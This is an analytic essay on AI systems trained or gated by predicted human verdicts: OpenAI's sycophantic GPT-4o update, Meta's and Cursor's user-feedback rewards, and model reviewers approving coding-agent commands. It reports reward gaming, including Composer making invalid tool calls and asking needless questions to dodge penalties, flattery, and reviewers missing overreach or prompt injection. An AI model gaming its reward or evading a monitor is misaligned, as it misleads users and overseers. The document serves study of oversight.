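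OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. During training the model writes answers that no user has seen, so some predictor must have estimated how users would react to them. OpenAI has not described this predictor.

The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

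An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 4 points higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores 0.8 points higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4). If both are added, with 20% each, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2). A team that tested one change at a time would see no problem. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

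Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations were generally positive, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. In an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the test partly measured the same reaction that training had rewarded. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. The test could have shown that a predictor misjudged users' reactions, but not that the reactions themselves were mistaken.

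Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company followed the users' reactions rather than the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). If they are right, people at the company had identified the problem, but the company gave more weight to the test results.

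Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restored version was itself one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer view may not be enough, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that test users were also more likely to return daily to the flattering version. They also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it makes return visits a doubtful measure of benefit.

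OpenAI also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. This addresses the mistake more directly because it lets experts overrule users' immediate verdicts.

### Meta's predictor of Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a message, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts because they were common enough to train on and easy to interpret. Hearts also correlated more strongly than thumbs-up with whether new users were still active in their second week.

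The team trained a predictor with 8 billion parameters on a million examples, after raising the share that had received a heart to 10%. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the predictor scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time.

They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), as scored by models fitted to annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

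| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase on about 1,000 hearts per million messages is about 280 more. The smaller gain is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. In fact, one user sends many prompts, and some users give hearts much more often than others.

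Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at the higher weight as 16%, but this percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The loss is 0.25 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that an annotator would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% at the lower weight.

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time.

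### Why a good forecaster can still be gamed

Before these experiments, the team had used the same predictor to score ten earlier models' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested those models on users. Han and colleagues concluded that the predictor could help decide which models to release.

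None of the ten models had trained directly on hearts, so training hadn't pushed any of them toward messages the predictor overrated. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often add one as a conversation ends. If, for example, 0.2% of well-timed goodbyes get a heart and badly timed ones get none, a predictor that gives every goodbye 0.2% will still forecast ordinary models' heart rates correctly, because they almost always say goodbye at the right moment. But a policy trained on that predictor gets the same reward for a goodbye in the middle of a conversation as for one at the end. The correlation across the ten ordinary models can't reveal this problem, because none of them had learned to say goodbye at the wrong time.

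However, goodbyes explain only a small part of the extra hearts. At the higher weight, an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye". Even if these were twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the warmer tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

So the predictor was largely right that people would give more hearts. The more serious weakness may be the hearts themselves, which people give more reliably for warmth than for usefulness. Han and colleagues found that their predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

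### Why Meta stopped using such predictors as direct rewards

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained predictors of several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user writes again within ten minutes, but judged these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

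The team gives four reasons why a predictor of users' reactions can reward the wrong things. People often add a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learns to favour flattery. They also tend to reward the final answer but not a useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor learns to favour long answers. The proportion of positive reactions differs between topics such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the topic instead of the answer. Its score may also reflect the user's mood earlier in the conversation. The team used the predictors only to help choose example answers for training, and took its main reward from trained annotators' comparisons.

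That reward could also be overoptimised. For most successful versions, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the previous version's between 50% and 65% of the time. For version 12, this predicted win rate was 70.7% on prompts from users, but only 43.7% under a reward model for internal conversations. In the live test, *engagement depth*, the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the predicted win rate below 65%. The next three versions did better, but the team had also changed its data and annotation guidelines, so the limit may not be the only reason.

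Their figures also show that a reward model can go out of date within weeks. One trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of test pairs from its latest batch, but on only 57.2% from the next batch, dated 25 days later. In another live test, engagement depth was 10.6% higher after reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's users than after training on prompts from earlier models' users.

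### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, releases new versions of its models to users several times a day to keep its data current. It began with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes using each acceptance or rejection directly as the reward. An alternative would be to train a model to predict acceptance and hide suggestions that score badly.

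In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.15, so the model should make it. At 10% it is −0.15, so silence is better. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01) and rejected fewer.

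In March 2026 the company described a similar system for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs automated tests before release. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

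One of the two ways Composer found to avoid bad rewards was to make invalid tool calls, meaning badly formed requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained one, so Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it would probably fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

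Composer's other trick, which was harder to recognise, was to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions would have been useful, but Composer had no incentive to stop asking, and it made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. Tab was deliberately designed to receive a reward of zero for doing nothing, but a similar loophole in Composer let the model avoid work the user had asked for.

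Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier with real users but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score. Real users want their code to work, so each trick in effect becomes a bug report. Training on real users also avoids the errors that come from simulating a person.

This works only if users notice the fault and the reward counts their reaction. In both of Cursor's examples, the reward was flawed. In one, users whose tasks ended in a broken call had reason to be annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those cases. In the other, Cursor discovered through monitoring, rather than from a drop in reward, that the model was asking too many questions.

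Users may also miss the fault. An edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for months and still count as a success. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who had ten minutes per program, approved more of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for faults that a programmer notices within the hour or so it takes to collect feedback.

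Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, with users judging a finished result instead of a single edit. But when Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said that one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to work out which steps deserve the reward.

### A mental-health chatbot

By September 2026 one company, Slingshot AI, had tried to anticipate such failures before exposing users to them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes Ash, the company's mental-health support chatbot. A predictor estimates 39 things a user might do next, such as gaining an insight, agreeing, complaining or returning on a later day. The reward combines 26 of these estimates, using weights the team chose by hand.

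The researchers first compared rewards in simulated conversations, using another model to predict whether each user would return. Choosing replies for agreement alone raised the predicted return rate by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as all the rewards combined (1.54). But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages encouraged users to dwell on their troubles. With one training method, replies collapsed into a repeated filler token, yet the predicted return rate rose by 7 percentage points.

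The team then ran a three-week trial of one version trained on the full combination, with about 6,700 users in each group. The return rate rose by 2.15 percentage points after one day and by 2.60 after seven. Users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings. The trial did not measure symptoms of depression, because too few users complete the questionnaires.

Real users also agreed with the new version more often. In the simulation, every trained version that changed the rate of agreement had lowered it, so the simulation was a poor guide to the behaviour most closely linked to flattery. Zhu and colleagues can't tell from their labels whether a change in agreement reflects flattery or trust. They didn't test the agreement-only reward on real users because they thought it too dangerous for vulnerable people, so the evidence that it does harm comes only from simulated users.

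### Reading a company's own tests

Unlike most laboratory experiments, these tests compared groups of real users who saw different models, often with enough users to detect small effects. When a company assigns users at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the new version changed people's behaviour.

It is often unclear which part of a new version caused the reported change. Meta's test of hearts is the clearest, because the three models differed in only one weight. OpenAI combined several changes in one update. Cursor's new model was also faster, and people who wait less may complain less even if the code is no better. Nie and colleagues report strong growth in use over nine months but say their model updates don't account for all of it.

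The companies also decide what to publish. Meta removed the rates of heart reactions from its chart of the ten models. Cursor's Composer report gives no group sizes or margins of error, and doesn't explain how the company identifies messages that express dissatisfaction. OpenAI explained its failure after users had complained in public. A company whose model flatters people more subtly may never face such complaints, so the published failures are probably not typical.

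Most of the measurements also cover short periods. Meta's tests of AI characters lasted a week each, and users usually give a thumbs-up or a heart within moments of reading an answer. Users' habits change more slowly, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that these changes can make an A/B test misleading even when the company records every reaction correctly. A model can improve its average by leading people to ask for things it does well.

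Suppose users approve 90% of a model's answers to easy questions and 50% of its answers to hard ones, and ask equal numbers of each, so its overall approval rate is 70%. A new model does worse on both, at 85% and 45%, but its vague replies to hard questions discourage people from asking them. If nine questions in ten are now easy, its overall approval rate is 81%.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the model influences people's questions after they have joined a group. A company could detect it by giving both models the same fixed set of questions. But a fixed set can miss progress, since people sometimes need weeks with a better model before they think to ask it for something harder.

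## Coding agents whose actions are approved by a model instead of the user

Cursor's users react to an edit after Composer has made it, but some actions need a verdict beforehand because they can't be undone. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a programmer's computer, where one bad command can erase a database or publish a password. The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user the command and lets her approve or reject it before it runs.

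In spring 2026 both companies introduced a mode in which a second model answers the approval prompt. For example, a user asks her agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent finds some on a server she shares with colleagues and proposes a command to delete them. The reviewing model reads the command and allows or blocks it without asking her. The predicted verdict directly controls an action instead of training a policy. The agent can act on an approval that no person gave, which raises a question of legal responsibility.

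### What the reviewer sees and decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version of auto mode that the company released in March. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, go to a reviewer model, which receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve a dangerous action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there.

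The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and rules for reading the user's intent. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A remark such as "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission.

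Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where commands can change only certain files and can't reach the network. An action needs approval only if it has to leave the sandbox. In April OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those requests to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox keeps the same limits. This reviewer sees more than Anthropic's does, including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. It weighs the user's intent against the likely harm, and may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

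After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops work after three denials in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews within a turn. The user can also reopen a blocked action. Claude Code lets her approve it by hand, but Codex sends her approval back to the reviewer, which may put its predicted verdict above her actual one and refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

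Both reviewers estimate what the user authorised, or what she would want stopped if she understood the command, rather than which button she would press. By August 2026 Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts, so a model that approved every command would have matched them 97% of the time and stopped nothing. The reviewers' estimates are closer to the user's considered verdict, and this approach applies Christiano's claim that a predicted human may judge better than a real one. But nobody has recorded those considered verdicts, so the companies have to test their reviewers on actions that someone other than the user has labelled as dangerous.

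### What the companies first reported

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. Auto-review checked them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

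Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users at OpenAI had approved by hand. This agreement rate shows that it seldom blocks actions users would allow. The team tested safety on artificial examples, because truly dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached while trying to help, for example by weakening security or deleting something irreversibly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee, since it checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a request that looked harmless.

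Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. That is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Some of the misses came from the reviewer's second look, which cleared overreaching actions that its quick first check would have blocked. The first check alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones.

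In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the specific action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the reviewer seldom blocks a harmless action. If one reviewed action in 1,000 overreaches, 10,000 actions include ten such cases, and the reviewer stops about eight. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so roughly five blocks in six are mistakes. This is tolerable only because the agent can usually respond to a mistaken block by making one more attempt, without interrupting the user.

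### The trial with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default on most of its plans in August, Anthropic compared the model that reviews actions in that mode with people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the trial. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The model judged the same commands.

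| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands and the model blocked 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked six that the model had allowed. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

The model and the testers reached the same verdict on only 247 of the 1,053 commands, or 23%. The model's advantage as a reviewer comes from disagreeing with testers' verdicts that were nearly all wrong. Judging it by agreement with people, the usual measure of a predictor, would therefore badly underrate it.

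The table also shows that these people would have added little protection beyond the model's. If either a person or the model could block a command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the model alone. People blocked about 15% of the commands that the model caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed the same. This decline is *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. But fatigue explains only part of the gap between testers and the model, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Many of them may have been approving prompts without reading them from the start.

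Every command in the trial was dangerous, so it didn't test whether a reviewer allows harmless ones, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% for harmless actions blocked suggests that auto mode is much more selective, though it came from other sessions and an earlier version. The company also doesn't report how many different commands the trial used. If there were only a few, the model's 89% rests on fewer independent judgements than 1,053 suggests.

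### Fatigue and harm in real use

Records from Claude Code suggest that its users experience fatigue, as paid testers do. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people think about plans but click through prompts. The difference supports that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because most prompts concern safe commands that deserve approval, and a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design.

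Many users had already stopped reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically allow some shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the name of a common programming language. Auto mode replaces very little review for such users, so it can make them safer without matching an attentive person.

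Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the actions in each session were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

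This comparison is weaker than the trial because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen it to suit the task. The difference could also come from how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. If each mode had 24 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and only 381 manual ones, the rates would be exactly 2.4% and 6.3%. The grader also had to decide what the user had asked for, which is the judgement the reviewer most often gets wrong. If the two models tend to judge consent the same way, the grader would overlook some of the reviewer's misses.

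### How far the trial supports the change

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read a command than a programmer whose own database is at risk, and they couldn't know everything she knows about her project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, using dangerous commands it had chosen, and it had a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping.

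*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent evidence about people's own projects. In its survey, 203 developers who use coding agents were asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

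For each kind of action, however, only 21% to 36% of developers said they often approved it without looking closely, and the share was lowest for reading passwords and other secrets. The answers were self-reported and the sample wasn't representative. Still, the survey suggests that developers look more closely at riskier actions, so the testers' 13.6% may understate how much users catch in their own work.

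In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the reviewing model would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation. He is most worried about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

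Anthropic paid outside companies to attack its system. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%, and it also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

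### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when the user's request is ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which an agent had to tidy up or restart things on a shared system. Each task had a fixed list of items the agent could act on, with similar items nearby that it had to leave alone. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the list. Some were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. The reviewer approved 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

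Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to sit on the boundary of what the user had authorised. The tasks show how the reviewer handles doubtful cases, but not how often such cases occur in ordinary work.

Seven months later, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a similar product. A good reviewer should block far more of the unauthorised actions than of the authorised ones. None of the three did:

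| Product | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers often had no way of knowing the right answer, because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that she means only her own. If she read the command, she might notice a colleague's file in it at once, because she knows what she meant. No model can recover that information from the conversation.

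Stronger reviewing models still missed most unauthorised actions. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 when the researchers repeated the test, and 82 when they replaced it with a stronger model. Adding the missing rules helped far more. Given one statement of what the agent could touch, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the unauthorised actions and blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised ones. When the agents started again with these statements, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the statements from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be.

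The remaining errors show that a reviewer can identify an action as unauthorised and still approve it. In one test, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Whether the user authorised an action is a separate question from whether it would do serious harm, and a reviewer that weighs one against the other can approve an action that breaks a clear limit because it would do little harm.

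Claude Code's reviewer model treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block an action. But Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space, and advises users who need certainty to write a fixed rule instead.

### Judging what a command does

A reviewer may also lack information about what a command will do, since the same command can clean up one project and destroy another, depending on which programs it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several approval systems on such tasks. In one collection, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no review. In a second collection, where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no review. These tests used an OpenAI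 model as auto mode's reviewer in place of Anthropic's, which might do better or worse.

An alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A reviewing model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper discards the changes. Caper lowered the harm rates to 6.7% and 7.8%, and it wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks in the second collection.

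Having a model predict the effects worked less well. It reduced harm in the second collection to 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because it was unsure when it had only a forecast. Much as with the shopping assistant trained on hindsight, the verdict improved when the evaluator could see what had happened. Caper can undo only changes inside its copy, so it has to cut off the network while a command runs, because data that has left the machine can't be recalled.

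### Careful review as the alternative

Anthropic's trial compared the model with people who mostly clicked through the approval prompts. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for a user who reads every command. In August, after seeing the trial's results, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Auto mode has nevertheless become the default for more users. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

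Careful human review can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed hidden defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although some tasks' defects were much harder to find. The study shows that effort and confidence are poor signs of a good review. However, it covered finished work, where defects can be subtle, and a dangerous command may be easier to recognise.

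Researchers could make a direct comparison by placing harmless imitations of dangerous commands in developers' own projects and giving some of the developers few enough prompts that they could read each one. Christiano's coin could select those prompts at random. In OpenAI's snapshot, sending the user a random 1% of the reviewed actions would interrupt her about seven times per 10,000 actions instead of 720. She might still not read them properly, since the testers in Anthropic's trial missed most dangerous commands even before they had had time to tire.

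## Who answers for a predicted verdict

A reviewing model can let a coding agent delete a colleague's branch without any person's agreement. The model can't pay for the damage or stand trial, so someone else has to answer for its approval. Whether a prediction can adequately replace a person's verdict also depends on why anyone wanted that verdict. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that human raters can play and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

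### Extension, evidence and authority

In the role Coyne calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake. InstructGPT mostly worked this way. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

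Raters can also provide *evidence*, either about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Designers who ignore such verdicts discard information. Raters with *authority* give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares a group of such raters to a "mini-legislature".

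A good prediction can replace a human verdict that serves as an extension of the designers' judgment or as evidence about facts. If raters are only meant to copy the designers, a model that copies them more closely does the job better. If raters are meant to report facts, they should be judged on accuracy, and the AI rater that checked Gemini's sentences was more accurate than the people recruited online. However, predicted verdicts are not new evidence. If a reward model is fitted to the ratings of 40 contractors and then scores a million answers, those scores are still based on the judgments of only 40 people.

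Authority is different because the purpose of asking the person is to let them decide. Suppose a pollster could forecast every election perfectly, and a government cancelled the vote and installed the forecast winner. The country would have the same leader, but the voters would not have chosen her.

Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. The last column below applies his examples to prediction:

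| Question | Role Coyne recommends | Could a good prediction replace the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence of customers' tastes | Yes, if it matches what the developer wants |
| Is this advice about a dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, if it matches the facts |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | Yes, while those views stay the same |
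| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | No |

The raters' role also determines how to test a predictor. Coyne notes that agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are all trying to match one standard, but not when they represent a divided public. A predictor's high agreement with a majority vote is therefore not evidence that it can replace people who were supposed to have authority.

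Many real instructions leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's contractors had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater could take this to mean company policy, her own opinion or the standards of her community. A reward model fitted to such ratings predicts a mixture of all three.

### Whether raters had authority to lose

A developer might reply that paid raters never had any authority, so replacing them with a model takes nothing away. Coyne finds it implausible that an individual rater has authority just from being a rater. He thinks a group might acquire it if the developer selects its members at random or makes them representative of the public. The developer would probably also have to agree to be bound by what the group decides. Contractors hired for their agreement with the researchers don't meet the first condition, and developers seldom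 explicitly agree to the second. The reply therefore succeeds for most RLHF as companies have practised it.

A model's accuracy does not justify substituting its prediction for a person's verdict where the person had authority before any AI was involved. A programmer may decide what happens to her own files because they are hers, whether or not she judges well. When she approves an action at a permission prompt, she gives her consent as well as her opinion, and a model can only predict that consent. She can delegate the decision by choosing to let a model review her agent's actions, but her use of that mode is weaker evidence of delegation when the product starts in it by default. When Codex's reviewer overrules a user's approval, the authority of the user's employer may justify the refusal if company policy requires it, but the model's accuracy alone would not.

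*Jury learning*, one of Coyne's own examples of authority, relies on prediction. A system models every annotator in a dataset, and a developer chooses which people or groups determine the verdict and in what proportions. This can give a minority more influence than a majority vote would. But the jurors are models of people who never see the new case, and the developer picks the jury. Jury learning is better described as a way for the developer to use authority openly than to hand it to the annotators.

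Medicine has a version of this problem in the *patient preference predictor*, a proposed model that would estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose, using information about her and about what similar people prefer. The usual alternative is to ask a relative, who also has to guess, so both options rely on a prediction rather than the patient's own verdict. If the aim is to find out what she would want, the more accurate guess is better evidence. But a relative may also have a right to take part in the decision, which a model would not have however accurate it was. A patient could settle part of the matter by agreeing to the predictor in advance. A survey in which most people accepted the idea could not replace her agreement, because it would only be evidence of what she might have agreed to.

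### Principles chosen by a company or by the public

Constitutional AI uses no human raters for harm, but Coyne applies the same roles to it. Writing the principles counts as extension, because specific principles carry the designers' preferences. When a model decides whether a principle applies to an answer, it draws on how people used the relevant words in its training text. Coyne treats this as evidence or, "in some sense", authority. He therefore calls the method a mixture of roles that is often incoherent in ordinary RLHF.

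The part about evidence is convincing, because a model that has read millions of uses of "polite" probably has information about what people consider polite. The part about authority is weaker by Coyne's own conditions, because nobody selected the writers of the training text to represent the public, and they did not know they were deciding how a chatbot should behave. If a company's constitution has any authority, it comes from the company's right to design its own product.

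*Collective Constitutional AI* has an outside group, rather than the company, decide on the principles. The group is chosen to be representative or legitimate in some other way, and a model then extends its judgement. People give real verdicts on the principles and predictions cover the rest, much as a legislature passes a law and officials apply it to cases. Coyne thinks this version probably combines authority with evidence, a mixture he considers generally more plausible than the others.

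The company still influences the result, because someone has to choose the group, word its questions, combine its answers and pick the model that applies the principles. A principle the public approved can also change in meaning if the model applies it more loosely than they would.

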